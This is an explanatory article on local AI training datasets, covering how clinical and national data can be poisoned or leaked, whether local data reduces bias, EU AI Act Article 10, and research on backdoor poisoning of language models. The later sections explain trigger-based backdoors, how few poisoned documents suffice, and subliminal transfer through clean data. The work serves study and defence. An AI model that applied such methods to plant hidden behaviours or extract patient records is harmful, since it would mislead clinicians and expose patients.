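# Poisoning and leakage of local AI training data, and what encryption and zero trust can do about them

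## What is a local dataset, and what can go wrong with it?

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits a set of examples well enough. Errors and private details in the examples can therefore end up in the finished model. The best-known models learn mostly from text and images that companies gather across the web. A local dataset is a narrower collection, gathered by or about a particular country, community or organisation and used to train a model for it. Hospitals, ministries, companies and language communities build such datasets partly because models trained on other people's data work less well for them. Doing so exposes them to two risks. Someone may add or alter examples to make the trained model behave as an attacker wishes, which is called data poisoning. The data may also leak, either from where it is stored or from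 the model itself.

Clinical notes are the clearest example of a local dataset. In *Domain-Specific Pretraining of NorDeClin-Bidirectional Encoder Representations From Transformers* (2025), Ngo, Tejedor Hernández and colleagues trained Norwegian models on about 8.8 million notes on adults treated by the gastro-surgical department of the University Hospital of North Norway between 2017 and 2022. They include discharge summaries, surgery records and nurses' notes. The team wanted a model that could read a note and assign the diagnosis codes that Norwegian hospitals use to record their activity.

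Government records can cover a whole population. Foresight, a model for predicting patients' future health, was trained on the records of about 57 million people in England. The training took place inside the health service's own secure computing environment, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The records included vaccinations, visits to general practitioners (GPs), hospital admissions and emergency attendances (pharmaphorum, *AI trained on NHS data 'may predict ill health in advance'*). The project used Llama 2, an open model from Meta, but Meta gained no access to patient data (Ball, 2025, *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*). NHS England paused the work in June 2025 after a joint committee of two doctors' bodies complained that it had not known GP data collected for COVID-19 research was being used to train an AI model (Digital Health, 2025,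 *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*).

For a small language, the dataset may be ordinary text with nothing private in it, and the difficulty is getting enough of it. DaBERT, a Danish model used for comparison in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), was trained on 9.5 gigabytes of Danish text. The single hospital department in Tromsø had more than that, with 13.2 gigabytes of notes after filtering. *EstLLM* (2026) instead starts from an existing multilingual model and continues its training for Estonian.

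### Where data sits and who decides about it

Data residency is the physical location where an organisation or its contractor stores and processes data. Data sovereignty is the authority of a state, people or organisation to decide how anyone may hold and use data about it. A country can have residency without sovereignty, usually because of cloud computing.

The Government of Canada's white paper *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud* (2018) explains that a cloud company with operations abroad may receive a foreign warrant or court order for data stored in Canada, and that some foreign laws allow it to hand over the data without Canada's knowledge. The government's *Digital Sovereignty* framework (November 2025) adds that using a Canadian supplier does not guarantee protection, but reports that the government found no documented case of a foreign state seeking Canadian enterprises' data from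 their suppliers. Policy Options (2026), a Canadian policy magazine, found that one in three of 201 software tools offering storage in Canada remained under the jurisdiction of a US parent company. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) describes a similar concern in France, where the national cybersecurity agency's SecNumCloud label for trusted cloud services aims to protect sensitive data from foreign laws as well as from criminals.

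Foresight could run only on NHS computers, but doctors still objected to how the health service had used their patients' records. Authority over data also does not always belong to a state. The Canadian framework leaves Indigenous data sovereignty to separate processes led by Indigenous partners.

### From collection to release

Many parties handle data before it reaches a model. At each stage, it matters who can read the data and who can write to it, meaning add, change or delete something.

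At collection, people add data as part of their ordinary jobs. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, list radiology technicians, pathology staff, people who document care in electronic records, data analysts and research coordinators. Any of them could plant bad data without touching the model's code. Patients can also add data indirectly where AI scribes draft notes from conversations in the consulting room. Abtahi and colleagues imagine a group that attends appointments and recites scripted histories to get false cases into the records, though they present this as hypothetical, know of no precedent and have low confidence in it. Just as many people can read the data. Tahera, Sidhu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of privacy in healthcare language models, mention nurses and doctors who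 export records for shift handovers through informal channels, with the identifying details still in them.

Labellers read each example and attach the answer that the model should learn to give. In the Norwegian project the labels were diagnosis codes, available for 87,938 discharge summaries, so the hospital had in effect done the labelling as part of its routine administration. Ngo and colleagues note that manual coding is prone to error, and a few deliberately false labels would presumably be hard to pick out among the honest mistakes. Where no labels exist, somebody has to show the records to people who can supply them. *Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* describes this as a serious obstacle in Estonian, a language of about 1.1 million speakers, because health records are too sensitive to share easily.

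System administrators can reach the servers and backups that hold the stored data. A cloud company that rents out the storage can too, unless encryption keeps it out. Tahera and colleagues add two kinds of outside attackers, ransomware groups that exploit unpatched servers and well-resourced intruders who copy backups or inject fabricated records into the message streams that hospital systems use to exchange data. A break-in at this point can let an attacker both read and write data.

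The few engineers who clean a dataset can change all of it at once. Ngo and colleagues used a tool to replace names, dates, locations and social security numbers with stand-ins. For the larger of their two models, they also dropped every document shorter than 50 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which left about 8.3 million files. Some person or program has to handle the raw notes before the names are removed, and by-products of the cleaning can remain after it is finished. Tahera and colleagues report that engineers often keep identifiers for debugging, so patient details persist in error logs and intermediate tables.

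Training comes next. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, usually on text or images from across the web, and fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Few hospitals could afford to pretrain a large model, so they tend to start from an open-weight one, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer can therefore influence the hospital's model, as can everyone who contributed to the pretraining data, which the hospital has never seen. The engineers who run the training can read the local data and change the weights. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, sort attackers by what they can access. Some can only slip samples into the training data, which is the most common assumption in the research. Others can edit the weights directly, publish a tampered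 adapter (a small add-on that modifies a model) for people to download, or upload data to a commercial fine-tuning service and observe the results.

Once a model is released, everyone who can send it a question becomes a potential reader of its training data. If the organisation publishes the weights, so does anyone who downloads them. Release doesn't let anyone new add to or change the data, unless the organisation later retrains the model on what its users type.

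### Poisoning and leakage

Poisoning is an attack on integrity. Integrity here means that the data and the model are what their owner takes them to be. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions an adversary wants. Poisoning can also ruin a model, which NIST classes separately as an attack on availability. In either case, the attacker needs some way to write to the data, the labels or the weights. A backdoor is unwanted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, so somebody must also get the trigger into the input once the model is in service.

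Leakage breaks confidentiality, and an attacker needs only a way to read the data, such as a stolen backup. Data can also leak through the finished model, which may retain specific training examples as well as general patterns (memorisation). An attacker who can only send queries may then recover training examples from the model's outputs (extraction) or work out whether a given person's record was in the training data (membership inference). If the data came from a psychiatric clinic, membership alone is revealing. NIST warns that even if cryptographic methods keep data confidential throughout training, the resulting model may still leak some of it.

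*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) examines both poisoning and leakage in a hospital's language model. Corrupt data at the fine-tuning stage leads to incorrect diagnoses or manipulated output for specific inputs. The weaknesses that allow this include access to the training pipeline and a lack of filtering. Leakage can happen long after training, when someone crafts prompts that reconstruct the text of a patient's notes. A measure against one harm may not help with the other. For example, stripping names from the notes doesn't correct a false diagnosis in them, and someone can still use prompts to extract notes when the record system is locked against unauthorised changes.

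### Encryption and zero trust

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret string of digits, can restore it. The joint government guidance in the NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends encrypting data at rest (on disks and in backups), in transit (moving between machines), and in use (while a processor is working on it). Encryption in use is the hardest of these because ordinary software has to decrypt data before processing it.

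Zero trust is a security design that checks every request for access and trusts no user, device or network by default. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, so a computer on the hospital's network is trusted no more than one outside it.

### An invented health service

Suppose that a regional health service fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 clinical notes in a small language, so that the model can summarise a patient's history for the doctor on duty. Real projects resemble this example. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* used psychiatric notes from two Colombian hospitals, and it needed open models because the notes had to stay in a secure environment where everything ran locally. Fine-tuning can also work with far fewer than 20,000 notes. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language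 Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, training on 500 Japanese primary-care notes brought an open model, Gemma 2 27B, level with the commercial Claude 3.5 Sonnet at extracting facts about infections and vaccinations. Their scores were 0.906 and 0.875 out of 1, too close for the study to tell apart.

The invented service could have tried training on simulated conversations instead of patient data. Chowdhury (2026), in *Evaluating Fine-Tuned LLM Model For Medical Transcription*, fine-tuned a model on clinical conversations that students in Helsinki had simulated in Finnish. This avoids most of the privacy problem, but the simulated conversations may not resemble real ones. The service uses real notes. Clinicians write them, hired labellers supply a reference summary for each, a cloud company stores the encrypted collection, and doctors across the region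 query the finished model. The service faces four threats, of which only the theft of a key resembles a conventional break-in.

1. A corrupted note. Somebody with ordinary access to the record system writes or alters notes so that the model learns to pair a certain phrase with the wrong advice; a few hundred may be enough, going by the experiments that Abtahi and colleagues collected.
2. A dishonest labeller. The notes are genuine, but the labeller's summaries leave out, say, every mention of one drug's side effects.
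3. A stolen storage key. The thief gets hold of a copy of the collection, decrypts it and reads all 20,000 notes, while the model goes on working exactly as before.
4. A user who coaxes a patient's details out of the model. This person has a valid login and never touches the stored notes, and simply keeps asking questions until an answer repeats part of one.

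## Do local datasets make AI systems less biased?

Organisations take on these risks partly because they expect local data to make a model fairer. Cuong Le, chief strategy officer of the data-management company Data Dynamics, presents the industry's argument in insideHPC's *Amplifying AI Use Cases Through Data Sovereignty*. Le argues that a few global hubs control how AI develops, and that systems designed there neglect regional differences. If data stayed in its region of origin, he argues, models would learn from data that resembled the local population. His main example is European healthcare AI adapted to rural patients, whose needs differ from those of city dwellers. Le writes that "the more varied and representative the data, the less biased the AI becomes," but the article contains no measurements.

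Bias here means that a model serves some groups worse than others, either by making more mistakes about them or by repeating stereotypes. Le does not separate the claim that representative data reduces bias from the claim that keeping data in its region makes it representative. The first may well be true, and researchers have tested it. The second is a separate matter, since a hospital can hold every record on its own premises and still have very few from some kinds of patient.

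### How missing data turns into errors

Training reduces a model's error averaged over all the examples. A group that supplies few examples hardly affects that average, so the model mostly learns patterns that fit everyone else.

The average error rate can also hide the problem from whoever tests the model. Suppose the error rate is 20% for 5% of users and 5% for the other 95%. The average is 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5% = 5.75%. A buyer who sees only that figure would think the model works almost as well for everyone as it does for the majority.

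The average error rate is also a poor guide to improvement. Cutting the minority's error rate from 20% to 10% lowers the average to 5.25%, while cutting the majority's from 5% to 4% lowers it to 4.8%. A developer whose customers look only at the average therefore gains more from a small improvement for the majority than from a large one for the minority.

Adding examples from a minority group should help if the model makes errors on that group because it had too few examples. It will help less if the labels are wrong or if the group's cases are harder to judge from the model's inputs.

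### Photographs of household objects

Some of the first clear measurements of geographic and income bias came from image recognition. In *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019) tested six systems, five commercial services and one model built from public data, using photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. All six labelled a picture of soap in a Nepalese home as food. Accuracy was about 10% lower for households living on less than $50 a month than for those living on more than $3,500. It was roughly 15 percentage points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

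The same object often looks different in a poorer home, or appears in an unexpected place, such as a toothbrush in a house without a bathroom. DeVries and colleagues also mapped where the pictures in three popular training collections came from, as far as they could tell, and found very few from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia relative to population. The builders of such collections had usually searched the web in English, and a search for the same thing in Hindi brings up visibly different pictures.

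For *GeoDE*, Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues (2023) paid more than 4,500 people in six world regions to photograph 40 kinds of object. They then trained two classifiers on 38,353 images each. The first training set came entirely from ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures from the web. In the second, they replaced most of these with 29,820 of the new photographs. On a held-out set of the new photographs, the first classifier's average accuracy was 66.9% and the second's was 87.8%. Accuracy on African photographs rose from 62.7% to 86.7%, and the gap between Europe and Africa shrank from 7.2 points to 3.3.

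Much of that rise may have little to do with geography. The test photographs came from the same collection effort as the new training photographs, and accuracy also rose by 20 points on European pictures, which the web already supplies in abundance. On the separately collected photographs that DeVries and colleagues had used, accuracy rose from 60% to 69% across 13 kinds of object, but fell for dustbins and stoves. That nine-point gain is probably the fairer estimate. Some of it does seem to be regional, because when the team added photographs from one region at a time, accuracy rose more in that region than in Europe. At $1.08 each, the training photographs cost about $32,000, not counting the researchers' time.

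Taking more data from the web could avoid that expense, but in one study it narrowed only the accuracy gap between regions, not the gap between income levels. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, trained models on 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion pairs of images and text, using the same amount of computation each time. For their largest model, the gap between regions on the GeoDE photographs fell from 3.6 points to 2.7. The gap between income levels, on the household photographs from the 2019 study, stayed at about 32 points. That figure is not comparable with the income gap in the 2019 study because the scoring differed.

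Filtering the web data for quality, a common practice, improved results on the usual Western tests but worsened them on tests of cultural diversity. Seven less common languages, including Swahili and Telugu, together made up 0.8% of the data. When Wang and colleagues raised each of them to 1%, the model improved markedly in those languages and got only slightly worse in the others.

### Skin disease and COVID-19

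In medicine, the best-known experiment on this question concerns skin cancer. For *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (2022), Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues assembled 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics, each with a biopsy result. They matched dark-skinned patients as closely as they could with light-skinned ones by diagnosis, age, sex and date. They measured each model's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

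All three existing models that they tested did worse on dark skin. One of them, DeepDerm, scored 0.61 on light skin and 0.50 on dark skin, which is no better than guessing. It caught 69% of the cancers on light skin and 23% of those on dark skin. The team then fine-tuned the two models whose weights they had, using the diverse photographs:

| Model | Light skin, before | Dark skin, before | Light skin, after | Dark skin, after |
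|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Training methods designed to make DeepDerm fairer without new photographs had not reduced its gap, which strengthens the case that the data caused it. But the set contained only 48 cancers on dark skin, so each one caught or missed changes the detection rate by two percentage points. Some of the overall gain may come from the model learning how Stanford photographs lesions, although that should help both groups about equally. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which pools results from many studies, reports a usual gap of 0.07, somewhat below the 0.09 to 0.15 that Daneshjou and colleagues measured before fine-tuning.

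When a model for diagnosing skin disease moves to a new country, the change in diseases may matter more than the change in skin tone. The big training collections mostly contain images of cancers on light skin, while a primary-care clinic in a poorer country sees a lot of eczema, scabies and fungal infection on darker skin, so a model that fails there could be failing for either reason. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two. They used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy over the disease categories so that common ones do not dominate. A model trained on cancer images fell from 0.62 on familiar conditions to 0.21 on a collection dominated by other diseases, where guessing among the seven categories would score 0.14. With the mix of diseases held roughly constant, the gaps between skin tones were 0.10 to 0.18 across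 four models, and accuracy was sometimes lowest on the lightest skin.

The comparison is rough, because the two tasks differed and all the photographs used to separate the effects came from the United States. If it holds, a clinic may need examples of its own diseases more urgently than examples of its own patients' skin, and it may not need many. Kunwor and colleagues found that one model with broad dermatology training scored 0.41 with ten labelled examples per category, slightly above the 0.36 it reached with the full training set. The choice of starting model mattered a good deal, as the cancer model reached only 0.19 with ten examples per category.

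The EXAM study shows why it can be a mistake for a hospital to train a model only on its own patients. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions on five continents, most of them hospitals, built a model to predict how much oxygen support a patient arriving at an emergency department would need over the next 24 and 72 hours. They trained it on chest X-rays, vital signs and laboratory results from 16,148 cases, using federated learning. Each site kept its data, trained the model on its own cases and sent only the changed weights to a central server, which combined them and returned the result for another round.

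*Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021) compared a shared model with models that each site had trained alone. For the 24-hour prediction, the shared model's average AUC was 16% higher even when tested on each site's own patients, and 38% higher when tested on patients from all the sites. Sites with few cases, or with mostly mild ones, benefited markedly. The researchers explain this by noting that an age group that is rare at one hospital may be common at another. Performance stayed similar when sites sent only the largest quarter of their weight changes. The study compared hospitals, so it is only indirect evidence about bias between groups of patients.

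A later Brazilian study shows the role of sample size more clearly. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample*, used records of 17,022 patients from 21 hospitals to predict deaths. The hospitals that gained substantially from training together had fewer than 500 patients, and the smallest had 86. A model trained on so few people learns chance patterns in the sample as well as real ones. The gains also depended on the kind of model, with collaboration raising AUC by an average of 0.06 for neural networks and 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

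### Regional language models against general ones

For language models, the evidence is more mixed, and much depends on size. *MSQA* (2026), a test of factual questions written in their original languages, includes two models with 1.7 billion weights each. CroissantLLM, which its developers oriented towards French, answered 13.10% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3, a general multilingual model, answered 3.57% correctly. The gap is what one would expect if local text helps, but the models differ in more than their share of French text.

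*The Masked Advantage* (2026) gives one reason local datasets might make AI systems less biased. Its experiments on about 80 models separated proficiency in a language from knowledge of a place. The models were consistently more proficient in English, yet nearly all had better access to local knowledge when asked in the local language. This suggests models get a good deal of that knowledge from local-language text.

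Regional models have often done badly against the largest general models. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general model, with models that companies and institutes had built as national or regional alternatives to American ones. They used between 100 and 227 questions for each country, from sources such as citizenship tests and school exams. Local developers had made two of the regional models by further training Meta's small Llama 3 8B.

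| Language of the questions | Regional model | Its score (%) | Score of its starting model (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen2-72B | 85.3 | – | 81.7 |
| French | Mistral-123B | 95.2 | – | 98.1 |
| Korean | HyperClovaX | 71.7 | – | 87.6 |
| Thai | Typhoon-Llama3-8B | 45.8 | 47.1 | 72.7 |
| Norwegian | Nordic-Llama3-8B | 61.4 | 62.4 | 95.1 |

The Thai and Nordic results are the most discouraging, because local training barely changed either model's results. The Nordic model came from Sweden, so Norwegian questions may not have fully suited it. When native speakers graded longer answers for cultural fit, GPT-4o scored 5.0 out of 5 in Norwegian and the Nordic model scored 1.8, though only 15 people took part across all six languages.

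The Korean results partly support both sides. HyperClovaX scored 16 points below GPT-4o but more than 14 points above the large French and Chinese models. Among small models, the Korean Exaone scored 44.8% and Llama 3 8B scored 37.9%. Local data may well have helped at a given size, but not enough to match a stronger general model.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and general models have improved greatly since. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions, mostly from local exams, in 91 languages. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 79.7% correctly when asked in the original language. The best open-weight model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.3%. The larger version of Apertus, a Swiss open model intended to serve many languages, scored 38.5%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The study was not designed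 to compare single-country models with general ones, so it can't show whether a good Ghanaian model would beat Gemini on questions about Ghana.

The study by Romanou and colleagues shows where local datasets could help. The four leading commercial models scored 14.5 points lower on facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices and local historical figures, than on widely documented facts about a region. The models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the original language on 13.6% of the regional questions overall, and on more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares of these questions. More computing power is unlikely to supply facts that are missing from the training data, so somebody will probably have to collect them.

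A ministry choosing a public chatbot can try the strongest commercial model first. A hospital that must run everything on its own machines can only choose between an unmodified open-weight model and the same model trained further on local data. The Thai and Nordic results give the hospital reason to compare the two before assuming that the training helped.

### When the local records are wrong

A model can learn the wrong thing from plentiful local data if the labels are wrong. In the Stanford study, Daneshjou and colleagues asked three experienced dermatologists to judge the photographs without seeing the biopsies. By majority vote, the three identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases alone, the figures were 93% and 62%. Many developers rely on this kind of judgement to label their data. A model trained on such labels would learn to classify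 some cancers on dark skin as harmless, and a test based on the same labels would count those errors as correct answers. Collecting more photographs and labelling them the same way would not fix the problem.

Prejudice gets into records in a similar way. If doctors in a district have tended to put women's chest pain down to anxiety, their notes will list anxiety as the diagnosis, and a model trained to reproduce those diagnoses will do the same. To guard against such local habits, the EXAM researchers left out reported symptoms and doctors' impressions, which they expected to vary with clinical practice, and had the model predict what treatment patients received or whether they died. But treatment depends on doctors too. If a hospital had been slower to give oxygen to some patients, the model could have learned that those patients needed less.

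More data of the same kind doesn't remove stereotypes. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the largest model associated a random image with the label "male" rather than "female" about 87% of the time, whether it had trained on 1 billion pairs or 100 billion. Text in a local language also doesn't necessarily reflect a local outlook. Chae and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained exclusively on Arabic still showed Western biases.

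National data can represent the average citizen well and still contain almost nothing about a small minority. If each of the invented health service's 20,000 notes concerns a different patient, a minority that makes up 2% of patients supplies 400 notes. If one in a hundred of those patients has a particular disease, the service has four notes to learn from, and fewer if it sets some aside for testing. Even if it used all four for testing and the system made one mistake, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 80%. The service could oversample the group, as Wang and colleagues did with small languages, or look for similar patients elsewhere, but it would first have to notice the gap. Privacy protection may make the problem harder. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what training produces, can reduce accuracy more for small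 groups than for large ones.

### Does it matter who controls the data?

In the GeoDE project, people in Nigeria, Indonesia and Colombia took the photographs, while the American-based research team owned the copyright and trained the models. Accuracy on African photographs still improved. Stanford held all the images in the skin-cancer experiment, and a more diverse set of patients was enough to close the gap. In EXAM, each institution kept its own records, but the better model came from combining what they had all learned. None of these experiments changed who controlled the data while keeping the data itself the same, so they support representative data as a remedy for bias but provide no direct evidence that local control is one.

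Local control may still affect which data is available. Flores and colleagues believe that keeping records on site encouraged institutions to join EXAM, which depended on their data. Romanou and colleagues worked with native speakers and regional associations to find exam questions, and about 78% of their benchmark was previously unpublished. Local people are also more likely to notice a wrong label or a missing group. These advantages are plausible, but these studies did not measure how much they reduce bias. Communities may also want authority over their data for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as with Indigenous data governance.

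### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act similarly requires the data behind high-risk systems to suit the people those systems will serve. High-risk systems include tools for recruitment, credit scoring and emergency triage. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Developers must also account for the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires.

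The article requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance. The article sets no maximum difference in error rates between groups and does not require anyone to collect or store the data locally. A developer could meet the geographical requirement with imported data that matched the local population well enough, and records from a nearby hospital would not necessarily meet it.

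Testing for bias often requires knowing which group each person belongs to, but details such as ethnicity and health are among those that EU privacy law protects most strictly. A 2026 amendment to the EU AI Act, the Digital Omnibus, extends the legal basis for processing data to detect bias in certain cases, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The amendment also postponed Article 10. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, just before most of the Act's provisions were originally due to apply on 2 August. Article 10's obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety legislation, according to Loyens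 & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

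## How does poisoned data change a model, and how much is needed?

A small number of poisoned entries in a hospital's records can have a large effect on a model because they all teach it the same thing. Most wrong entries are honest mistakes, which mislead the model in many different ways. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes, regardless of how much clean text was in the training data.

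### What poisoning can do to a model

The crudest attacks make a model perform worse. Li and colleagues reproduced one such attack, AutoPoison, by corrupting a tenth of the answers in a fine-tuning set of 52,000 examples. Three models with 1 to 4 billion weights then refused 24% to 27% of ordinary requests. Users would soon notice the problem, even if they didn't suspect an attack.

A backdoor is harder to notice because the model works normally until the trigger appears. The trigger can be an odd string of characters or the subject of a request. In another attack that Li and colleagues reproduced, about 520 poisoned examples among 52,000 taught the models to insert a harmless line of code when responding to requests about the programming language Python. They did so for 64% to 72% of those requests and at most 1.5% of comparable requests on other subjects. But poisoned examples meant to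 make the models write negatively about a politician made them write more positively, possibly because the model that generated the examples had got the tone wrong.

Some targeted attacks need no trigger, because the task itself sets them off. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open-weight models on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were creative writing that mentioned a name, place, animal or year of the attacker's choosing. The chosen item then appeared in 38.8% of the models' poems on average across 16 versions of the attack. With the version that worked best on each model, the rate exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models. The item appeared in only 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, and scores on standard tests moved by about one percentage point.

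A country's name in a poem does no harm, but the same method might change what a model recommends, for instance by working one company's drug into every treatment summary. Sun and colleagues measured only whether the chosen word appeared, so their results don't show that a model's advice or apparent beliefs would change. The effect also weakened as the writing got longer, from 34% at 100 words to 12% at 1,000. Getting a model to use a word in every kind of task seems much harder. When Li and colleagues tried to use AutoPoison to make models mention McDonald's in answers of all kinds, only 4% to 7.4% of answers mentioned it, even with a tenth of the data poisoned.

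### Why training picks up a rare pattern

A training program works through the data in small batches. For each batch, it calculates the gradient, which is the direction to move all the weights to make the correct output more likely. It then moves them slightly in that direction.

A training example pushes harder on the weights when the model predicted it poorly. If a language model gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, the usual measure of error is −ln *p*, and the push on that token's score is 1 − *p*. A routine word that the model expects with probability 0.9 has an error of 0.11 and a push of 0.1. If the attacker's text follows a trigger that the model has never seen, the next token might have a probability of 0.001, which gives an error of 6.9 and a push of 0.999, about ten times the push from the routine word.

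Poisoned examples also affect a model more when they are consistent. A trigger that never occurs in the clean data is always followed by the same kind of text, so every example containing it pushes the model the same way. The word "patient", by contrast, appears in thousands of sentences that continue in different ways, so many of the pushes cancel out. Models use the same process to learn about a rare disease from a handful of mentions, so a developer can't simply turn it off.

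This also suggests why the size of the dataset might matter little. The program averages a poisoned document only with the other documents in its batch, so adding more batches does not weaken the document's effect on that update. Later batches may, however, gradually overwrite what the model learned from it.

### A number of documents, not a percentage

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so this assumption implies that they are harder to poison. Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch.

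The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

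The team measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and took an increase of 50 as a sign of noticeably broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the result.

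The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up about 0.00016% of its data. They made up 0.0035% of the data for the 600-million-weight model. An attacker who believed that 0.1% of the data had to be poisoned would have prepared about 155,000 documents for the largest model.

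The team then used an existing model, Pythia, to test a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. However, the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many of them. The researchers suspect, but have not tested directly, that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates to learn a backdoor, so it learns less from ten poisoned examples in one batch than from ten spread over ten batches.

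The fine-tuning results matter more to most local projects. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples required barely changed when they increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They also taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, using the company's commercial fine-tuning service. The attack passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. Under the formula the team fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples, though other formulas might fit as well.

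The learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, made a bigger difference. In a set of 1,000 examples, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

These experiments don't show that 250 poisoned examples would be enough for every backdoor or every model. Producing gibberish, changing language and dropping a refusal are all simple behaviours, and a model with 13 billion weights is small by current standards. A backdoor that made a model recommend subtly wrong doses for one group of patients might take many more examples to learn. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complicated behaviours need more poisoned examples.

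### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clean data made little difference in those experiments, but adding it can also make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. This produced 5,000 examples, none containing any German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these examples never answered in German. They then trained another fresh copy on the same examples plus 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. This copy gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael, and to none that mentioned other names.

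The lists can pass on a preference for German through subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs have nothing to do with the trait. In this kind of experiment, both models need to start from the same weights.

Longer training does not explain the result. When the team trained the model on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the full mixture required, it still gave no German replies. Even with 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, at most 4% of replies were in German. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of German replies peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned and fell to zero when all of them were.

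Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a statistical method that fits data while penalising large coefficients. Their model has one feature for the task, continuing a list of numbers, and another for the trigger, the name Michael. Every poisoned example contains both, so these examples alone don't determine which one goes with German. The task makes up far more of the prompt than the name, so a small coefficient on the task can fit the data at a lower penalty than a large coefficient on the name. The regression therefore links German to the task, and the model answers ordinary questions in English because they contain no list of numbers. The clean examples contain the same task without German, which makes the name the better explanation.

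The team expresses this as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

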